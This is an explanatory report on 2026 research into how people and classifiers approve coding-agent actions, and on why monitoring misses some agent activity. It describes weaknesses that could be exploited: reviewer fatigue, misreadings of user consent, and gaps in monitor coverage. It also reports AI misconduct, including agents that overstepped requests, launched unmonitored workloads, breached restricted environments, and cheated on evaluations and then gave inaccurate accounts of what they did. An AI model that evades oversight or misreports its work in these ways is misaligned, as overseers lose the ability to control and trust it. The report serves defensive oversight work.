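Even an attentive reviewer can fail if the approval prompt leaves out important facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is slang among developers for running an agent without approval prompts.) In 158 reports, someone had suffered confirmed harm, and the others described attacks or weaknesses.

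Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information; six involved both. One example is a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, a routine command for installing software. Approving it runs whatever code the file contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

The 105 reports don't provide a miss rate, because people rarely complain publicly about a command they successfully refused. Inattention was only part of the problem, since in most cases nobody examined the action, and in others a person was asked to judge a command whose effect they couldn't see. Review was also one of several causes. Zhong and colleagues traced 168 reports partly to the model's mistakes and 218 partly to the harness, and many reports fell into more than one group.

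Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether more information helps approvers. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four approval screens and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file of raw invoice records. The recipient and the file name both look fine.

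| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

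Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but only 20 people used each screen, and the estimated difference between the last two rows is compatible with no effect. Hossain and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not preregister it.

The better screens also took about twice as long to use as the plain prompt. At the median time per request, reviewing 100 requests a day would take about 55 minutes with the consequence screen and 27 with the short description. A company could use the fuller screen for a handful of consequential actions, but developers would probably start skipping it if it appeared for every command.

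Missing information can't be the main reason for Anthropic's result. The swapped prompts contained clearly dangerous commands, so anyone who read and understood them could have seen the danger.

### The reviewer wants the task done

The person who answers an agent's permission prompts is usually also the person waiting for the result, so the prompts don't provide the usual separation of duties. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users have to pursue their own goals and supervise the agent at the same time. Refusing a command delays the work immediately, while approving it has a downside only in the rare case where it does harm. A developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

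The reviewer also sees the agent's suggestion before forming their own view, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on software that warns about prescribing errors. Correct advice reduced errors by 58.8%, but incorrect advice increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without it.

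The effect of missing warnings is the more worrying result for agent approvals. If a harness puts a red label on commands it detects as risky, reviewers may come to treat every unlabelled command as safe and catch fewer of the dangerous ones it fails to detect. The prescribing experiment didn't test people supervising AI agents, so a company that uses such labels should test its reviewers on unlabelled dangerous commands as well.

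### People catch more when the request is plain

Reviewers did much better in an experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) analysed results from 113 participants who did not work in the software industry, having preregistered the main measures and analysis. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

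The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had a language model that let eight actions through and passed the other ten to them, including all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

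The people who judged every action approved 40.3% of the assistant's overreaching actions. Thirty of the 34 approved its request to call the airport to confirm a flight. Without that request, the approval rate was 32%.

Approving an action outside the assigned task isn't always a mistake. Someone who reads that the assistant proposes to buy a lounge pass and approves has arguably authorised the purchase, even though the original task did not include it. Yan measured whether actions stayed within the assigned task, not whether the user would regret them.

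The standing rules were meant to settle such questions before the assistant acted, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the simulated day. They approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about (66.8%), and another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. In this group, 148 of 245 overreach actions (60%) went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

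It is unclear why the rule-writers were so permissive. Their prompts left out whatever they had already ruled out with "never", so the remaining requests may have been ones they were more inclined to accept. That can't be the full explanation, because the 60% counts all the overreach, including the 31 actions that "never" rules blocked. Writing the rules might have made people feel that the assistant was already under control, but Yan's design can't test this. (Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the gap was similar among the people recruited at the start.)

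Some participants also approved actions they had ruled out before the simulated day. "Ask" rules later required their approval for 56 actions they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

The rules that settled an action without asking worked as intended. Both of the private-information actions were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking any useful work, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants could not have known this in advance, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice. A company that writes "requires human approval" into its agent policy makes the same choice, and its protection then depends on how people respond to the prompt.

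### Why the catch rates differ so much

In the experiments, reviewers caught between about one in seven and three in five of the dangerous actions, even when each saw only an ordinary prompt.

| Experiment | Requests that the reviewer should refuse | What the prompt showed | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in the whole session | A command | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | A short description | 45.0% |
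| Yan, every action judged | 7 of 18 | A plain description, with the data, recipient or amount | 59.7% |

One difference is that bad requests were rarer in Anthropic's study than in Yan's. Yan's participants saw an inappropriate request every two or three actions, so they had good reason to stay suspicious. A tester in Anthropic's study might have approved dozens of harmless commands before seeing the dangerous one.

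Yan's requests were also easier to judge. Anyone can form an opinion about spending $25 or reading private messages, and participants had just answered eight questions about when an assistant should be allowed to do such things. They spent only about eight seconds on each action, but they had just 18 to review. They also only had to supervise, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to complete coding work.

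These differences all affect the result in the same direction and occurred together, so the comparison can't show which matters most. Refusing an unwanted purchase is also not equivalent to refusing a dangerous command. Anthropic's conditions are closer to those at a company whose developers use coding agents, in that danger is rare and the reviewer's attention is divided. Neither experiment reproduces the experience of risking one's own production system.

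### More approvals can mean less safety

If reviewers' attention runs out, asking them about every action could be worse than asking about only some. Turan (2026) simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A guard program gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the guard escalates the rest to a human reviewer, so lowering the threshold gives the reviewer more actions to review.

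Turan assumes that the reviewer's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many requests the reviewer has already handled:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, or how many they can do before their attention slips. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 80% after 35 reviews and 50% after 50. It stays at 20% from 65 reviews onwards.

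A dangerous action can get through if the guard scores it too low and lets it run, or if a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more actions reduces the guard's misses but increases the reviewer's. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of actions works best, but still lets 42% of the dangerous ones through. If the guard escalates everything, 57% get through, because the reviewer handles roughly the last 60 of the 125 actions at the minimum reliability of 20%. With a reviewer capacity of 50, fewer get through, but escalating everything is still worse, at 39% compared with 22% at the best rate.

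An attacker can exploit the same limit. In the simulation, the reviewer approved a malicious action 40% of the time when it followed 50 routine ones and the guard escalated 88% of routine actions. When the guard escalated only 26% of them, the reviewer was still fresh enough to catch the malicious action.

No human reviewed any actions in this study. Turan states that the result follows from the assumed decline in reliability, and that someone would need to measure that decline in real people. The test actions also differ from real work, which consists mostly of harmless commands. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking.

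The least plausible assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of them early on and 5% later. With reviewers like these, even the best number of prompts could not raise the catch rate on reviewed actions above about 17%, so most of the protection would have to come from other controls.

However, Turan leaves out a possible benefit of asking less often. If the guard escalates only risky actions, a larger share of the prompts will be dangerous, and research on rare targets suggests that reviewers would then be readier to refuse. Yan's results do not yet support this. Participants who saw only the requests a language model passed on to them judged ten, seven of which were overreach. They approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than participants who judged all 18 actions. But 18 prompts is below the capacity of 25 in Turan's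 main example, so there may have been little fatigue to remove. An experiment with hundreds of prompts would be a fairer test.

### Watching instead of approving

Some people who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study of millions of interactions that Anthropic published in February 2026. New Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, since beginners who approve each step rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something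 goes wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* similarly describes experienced users as interrupting when something seems unusual.

It is reasonable to follow a whole run, because the person watching can see where it is heading, which a single command often doesn't reveal. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished.

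The interruption figures are weak evidence that people catch dangerous actions, though. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's list of reasons doesn't include danger. The rate per turn could also rise without users becoming more watchful, because turns may last longer when nobody has to approve each step, giving users more chances to interrupt.

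People also have to interrupt an agent in time to prevent harm. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch an agent continuously for that long. A destructive command may take only a second. In 83% of the file-damage reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user found out, the user noticed the harm immediately. Yet in 40% of the reports with a known outcome, some or all of the loss was permanent.

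This kind of supervision may also get harder over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the skills needed to step in when it fails. She called this an irony of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues apply it to agents. An experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns today may be relying on knowledge gained from years of doing the work by hand, which a newcomer who starts with automatic approval may never acquire.

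Interrupting therefore suits work that the company can undo, such as edits to code under version control, but not irreversible actions. Anthropic found a catch rate of 13.6% but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes more sense if the review is a separate job, in which someone who isn't waiting for the result examines one change and its likely effects. None of these experiments measured how well people do such reviews.

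## Does automated approval do better, and what does it miss?

In the tester study where people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In auto mode, a second language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Interactive sessions now normally start in this mode. Whether a company can rely on it depends on which actions reach the second model and how well that model handles requests that are less obviously dangerous than those in the study.

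### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's documentation, each action goes through a fixed order of steps, and the first step that settles the matter ends the process.

1. Fixed rules come first. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a permission prompt, and an "allow" rule lets the action run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to cover almost any program, because otherwise the riskiest commands would skip review.
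2. Actions that only read information run without review, and so do edits to files in the project folder, apart from some protected files.
3. Almost everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. It starts with a fast yes-or-no check, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the fast check comes out as "block", the classifier goes over the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
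5. A blocked action does not run. The agent receives a reason and usually tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again.

The last step needs a user. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, an unattended run ended once it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working. The blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent can go on proposing actions that the classifier might wrongly approve. A company that runs agents overnight should therefore set its own alarm for repeated blocks.

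The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. In testing, the classifier did worse when it received the removed material. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

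Auto mode needs the user's messages because many actions are wrong only if nobody asked for them. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action because it went far beyond the request. It would have been hard to handle this case with a fixed rule, since assigning that role is legitimate when an administrator has requested it.

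### What each result measures

Anthropic has published several results for auto mode, each from different material.

| Material | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | Missed 11% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company | Missed 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |
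| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4%, against 6.3% under manual approval |

The 52 cases of overreach are probably the closest to what an ordinary company would face, because an agent proposed each action while trying to finish someone's task. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. The 17% miss rate is about nine cases, and with only 52 cases in total, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 30%.

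Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it treats a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

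The slower check also causes many of the misses. On its own, the fast check missed 6.6% of the 52 cases and blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the slower check cut these false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, a trade-off Anthropic accepted. About 60% of the final misses were actions that the fast check had stopped and the slower one released.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% produces many mistaken blocks when dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode would, at these rates, stop about eight of them, miss two and block 40 harmless actions. A reviewer would find that five out of six blocked actions were harmless, and might well start approving them without checking carefully.

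Apollo's attacks were harder in one respect, because the company designed them to find the classifier's weaknesses. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and withheld another set. On the withheld set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore extended to attacks Anthropic hadn't studied. The overall fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% combines both sets, so it may somewhat overstate the improvement.

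The drop in miss rates from 17% to 11% to 7% isn't evidence of steady improvement, because the material changed each time. The tester study used clearly dangerous commands, whereas in many of the 52 real cases a user's request seemed to justify the action. The March results are also for a classifier running on an older model.

The figures for flagged sessions need even more care. They cover May and June 2026, and only accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded how severe the harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. "Serious" harm was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

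The 2.4% and 6.3% are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose 10,000 sessions in each mode included six with serious harm, and the system flagged those six among 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands trigger flags. The rate would be 6% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the system flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

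Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. But only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, so the agents resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, and the test shows little about the classifier. Blocking an action also isn't always safe. Willison (2026) relays another attack test in which auto mode sometimes stopped the agent from cleaning up after a compromise.

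### Vague requests and clear rules

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission vague, and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

Clearer rules can help an automated reviewer, at least when the problem is the company's policy and not the user's request. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 23 models on 28 rules, first without and then with examples of what each rule did and did not cover. The examples raised the share of violations caught by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points and reduced false alarms for 21 of the models. One model went from catching 89.3% of violations to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. The tool calls were synthetic, and Beno works at a company called Agent Approve,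 but adding examples to a policy takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, leaves fewer decisions to its reviewer because it works in a sandbox and the reviewer examines only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Only three of those refusals ended with a question to the user.

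The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The second figure suggests few false alarms, but people approve nearly everything, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer never examines harmful actions inside the sandbox, and that testers misled it into approving some commands.

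Approving an action also doesn't mean that the work is right. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong, that other models had written. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. The reviewers had limited information, but the results are a good reason not to treat approval of a command as a check on the code it installs.

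### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic published enough counts from the tester study to work out how far the two reviewers' misses overlap.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the classifier to approve a command stops 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The classifier stops 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that people approved.

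People refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If people's errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. Some of the commands may have looked harmless to any reviewer. Fatigue can't easily explain the overlap in errors, because the classifier's block rate didn't change with session length.

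The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way alongside a classifier, but automation bias could make them less careful. The six extra catches also don't measure what a separate review of one important change could add.

### Running the command first

Both reviewers in the tester study had to judge a command from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard rebuild command that deletes only old build files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because the projects' build scripts differ.

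Their remedy, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, switches off network access, runs the command and records what it does. It then summarizes the record in a short report that lists changed files, attempted connections, output and whether the command read any passwords or keys. A language model compares the report with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

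Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool did what the user wanted but also deleted or overwrote an unrelated file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. Without a reviewer, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The table shows how the same reviewing model performed when given different information.

| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
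|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A prediction of the effects as well | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The observed effects instead of a prediction | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented about as much harm as running the command and observing them (the difference was four tasks). Running the command helped by letting the model approve harmless commands it would otherwise have blocked out of caution. Caper added about half a second per approved command, and the reviewing model took about three seconds with or without a report.

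Who judges the effects also matters. In another system, by Zhong and colleagues, the agent receives a summary of its own changes and can undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, but 35.3% of those runs still ended in harm.

Caper did less well on SABER, a broader benchmark of risky coding tasks, but still better than the six systems Wu and colleagues compared it with. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, compared with 19.7% without any approval. But the agent also safely completed fewer tasks, 48.6% compared with 57.4%, because it refused or stopped to ask more often. Auto mode allowed harm in 14.8% of tasks, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so this figure doesn't measure the version Anthropic's customers use.

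The method only works for effects that a snapshot can reverse. An email or a payment can't be taken back, so Caper has to stop it from leaving the sandbox, and then nobody observes its full effect. A command may also behave differently the next time it runs. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to Caper. Caper seems most useful for shell commands in a development environment, where most of the damage is to files.

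### Which approvals should stay with people

The tester study is a strong argument against asking people to approve every command. The classifier caught far more than the testers and was not affected by fatigue. For the many users who already skip prompts, any reasonable classifier is an improvement. Anthropic accepts that someone who examines each action carefully may lose protection by switching to a classifier.

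People's one real advantage over the classifier is that they know what they meant. The person who wrote "clean up the PR" could say at once whether it covers overwriting the branch's history, while the classifier has to infer it.

Missing one dangerous command in nine may be tolerable when the company can undo the damage, but not when it can't. Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes production changes themselves is therefore compatible with its own study. The advice only works if people review those changes more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts, and there is some reason to doubt they will. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who gave agents more freedom in security and compliance work also approved actions without close review more often.

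A company shouldn't depend on either kind of reviewer to prevent the worst outcomes. When auto mode came out, the programmer Simon Willison objected that protections based on AI are unpredictable by nature, and said he would rather have a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss. But a sandbox can't judge whether an action that the task requires has gone too far.

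Companies can combine these controls in auto mode. Anthropic's configuration guide recommends central deny rules for actions that must never run, because the classifier can't override those rules. Softer block rules are less dependable because a developer's personal exception can cancel an organisation's rule. Ask rules keep a permission prompt for chosen commands, but they match the command's text, so they can miss the same operation written another way.

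An ask rule also sends the question to whoever is running the session. To involve someone else, the company has to put the check outside the agent, for example by setting the code repository to reject changes to the main branch until a colleague approves them. Auto mode's default rules don't replace this check, because they now allow changes sent straight to the main branch, which they blocked in March.

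## Which agent actions escape monitoring?

No form of approval stops every harmful action, so a company also needs monitoring that notices the ones that get through. Monitoring can limit the harm from an agent's action only if four conditions hold:

1. A log records the action, and the monitoring system can read that log.
2. The company can trace the record to a particular agent and to a person responsible for it.
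3. The monitoring system flags the action as suspicious.
4. Someone reads the flag while they can still limit the harm.

The losses at each step compound. In the invented example below, a company's agents take 1,000 harmful actions, and each percentage applies to the actions left after the previous step.

| Condition | Share that passes | Harmful actions left |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 90% | 900 |
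| Traced to an agent and a person | 80% | 720 |
| Flagged | 90% | 648 |
| Flag read in time | 75% | 486 |

Monitoring works for fewer than half of the harmful actions, even though none of these percentages looks alarming. Reading every flag in time would raise that number from 486 to 648, while a perfect detector would raise it only to 540.

People can sometimes repair the damage from an action without tracing it to an agent. For example, someone who gets an alert about deleted rows can restore them. But until they know which agent deleted the rows, they can't stop it from doing so again.

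A company can easily overestimate the share of harmful agent actions it records. It may record 90% of all its agents' actions but a smaller share of the harmful ones, because the agents without logs are probably also the ones that nobody reviewed.

### Where the record breaks

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a parcel is going to the wrong address. The shop's support agent starts a second agent to look up the order, asks the courier's tool server to redirect the parcel, and runs a script that refunds the delivery charge. (A tool server is software that carries out agents' calls, and another organisation often runs it.) The script also refunds 300 other customers. Companies can lose track of an action at four points in this example.

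The payment system records the refunds under the account that the script used, which doesn't identify the agent if a dozen agents share it. Static API keys cause the same problem. An API key is a string of characters that a program presents to gain access to a service, and a static key stays the same until someone changes it. The service can't distinguish between programs that use the same key. Static API keys are among the most common ways for agents to log in, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026).

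The shop can log the request it sent to the courier's tool server and the reply it received, but not what the server did in between. If the server also changed the customer's default address, only the courier may have a record of it. The agent's summary is a poor substitute because agents sometimes misrepresent what a tool returned, as Mitchell and colleagues note. The shop would need the courier to agree to share its logs, and each request would need an identifier so that staff could match the two sets of records.

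The second agent may exist for only a few seconds. If its log disappears with the temporary machine it ran on, the shop can't tell what it looked up. Even if the log survives, it is hard to use without the identifier of the run that started the agent, because an investigator would see an order lookup with no apparent reason. An agent can also start another without the monitoring that applies to itself. OpenAI has seen several cases in which its agents launched workloads that ran unmonitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The company plans to require a case that monitoring is adequate for every category of workload, and to automatically stop workloads that don't meet this requirement.

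When an agent issues refunds by running a script, the harness may record only one action, "run the refund script", while the payment system records 301 refunds. A team that monitors only the harness would see nothing unusual. The payment team's log shows the refunds but not the customer's request that led to them.

To connect these records, a company needs the same facts about every important action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists the agent's identity, the person or system that started the work, the authorisation in force at the time, and the environment and its policies. The authorisation must be recorded because permissions change. An agent may have had permission to issue 301 refunds in March and lost it by the time anyone investigates in May.

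Asking the agent what it did doesn't make up for an incomplete log. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and that all five cheated in some of them. When AISI asked the models about it, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but a mistaken account is as unhelpful to a company as a dishonest one. An office agent may be more forthcoming than a model under test, but a company can't assume so.

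Monitors also need the log to remain intact. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training AI models recommend keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The same precaution makes sense for any agent whose credentials would let it edit its own log.

### Few companies can trace every action

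Only 28% of organisations can reliably trace their agents' actions to a human or a system across all environments, according to the same Cloud Security Alliance article. Another 46% can do so in some environments, 9% can't at all, and 16% are unsure.

These figures come from a survey of 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) discloses that Strata, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, financed the survey and helped design it. Like the earlier vendor-funded surveys, it is more credible as evidence that a weakness exists than as a precise measure of how common it is. The survey is also more than a year old, and some companies will have improved their logging since.

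Even the 28% may be too high, because a respondent could answer yes if the trail led to "a system", which at some companies may be a shared account with no clear owner. Tracing an action to an agent is also of limited use if nobody is responsible for the agent. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

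A company with a tracing product may still be unable to trace all its agents' actions. In the Strata survey, 45% of respondents said they had end-to-end session tracing, which should follow a piece of work from start to finish. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% had such tracing but couldn't reliably trace actions everywhere (45% − 28%). A likely reason is that the product covers only some of the places where agents run. Respondents' agents ran in public clouds (66%), on company premises (37%), in private clouds (36%) and in hybrid set-ups (38%), so many companies had agents in more than one of these.

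For the 46% who can trace actions in some environments, the risk depends on what agents can do in the others. It is low if the untraced environment is a test server with invented data, but high if it is the payment system. These companies could keep agents with consequential access out of untraced environments until they have fixed the logs. The 16% who were unsure should probably assume that they can't trace actions reliably, since they might otherwise find out only during an incident.

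### Ten harmful actions in 100,000

Even with complete and traceable records, an organization still has to find the harmful actions in them. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic measured the same false alarm rate for auto mode on its employees' tool calls.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
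|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 400 | 409 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 99,590 | 99,591 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Only nine of the 409 alerts are real, or 2.2%. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it is the same one that makes most of auto mode's blocks mistaken when dangerous actions are rare. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

dh / (dh + f(1 − h))

where h is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Here h is 0.0001.

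A better detection rate would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real. If the monitor caught all 10 harmful actions, 10 of 410 alerts would be real, or 2.4%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.04% would help far more, because 9 of 49 alerts would then be real, or 18%.

Reading 409 alerts at five minutes each takes 34 hours. If the agents take 100,000 actions a day, the company needs more than four full-time reviewers. A team with time for only 100 alerts, picked at random, would find about two of the nine real ones, lowering the effective detection rate from 90% to about 22%. With about 44 false alarms for every real alert, the reviewers might also dismiss one of those two.

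One remedy is to filter the alerts before a person reads them. If a second automated check kept 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 28 alerts would remain, eight of them real. But monitoring as a whole would then catch 81% of the harmful actions instead of 90%.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several such stages in the company's internal monitoring. The first uses activation probes, classifiers that need little compute and check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company tuned the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the whole history. For sensitive workloads, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network logs before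 any alert goes to a person.

OpenAI also sends the language model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. This sample is the only part of the design that can reveal what the probes routinely miss, and a company could copy it cheaply. But it works better for common failures than for rare ones. If the probes missed a single harmful action among 100,000, the sample would have only a 5% chance of including it.

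A correct alert is useless if it arrives too late. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, respondents to the survey for Zenity said that detecting and responding to agent incidents took hours or even days. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend that a serious alert both page someone on call and pause the run automatically, which gives that person time to read the alert. Automatic pauses suit the few actions that could cause irreversible harm, but pausing for all 409 alerts would interrupt harmless work 400 times.

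### AI laboratories have gaps too

Monitoring at AI laboratories has also missed whole categories of agent activity, even though the laboratories know their own models well and employ specialists to monitor them. One of these categories was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The model may use tools during this stage, so it can cause real harm before it is deployed.

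When the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research began testing OpenAI's monitoring in July 2026, it did not cover reinforcement learning runs, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the three-week test, in which the two organisations had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

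For GPT-5.5 and stronger models, the testers also estimated that OpenAI's system could check about 75% to 94% of what agents did inside the company, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If harmful actions were spread evenly across all this activity, a monitor that caught 90% of those in the part it could check would catch 68% to 85% of all harmful actions. The wide range in estimated coverage suggests that coverage is hard to measure even with access to the code. OpenAI has since said that it fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this when it published its findings.

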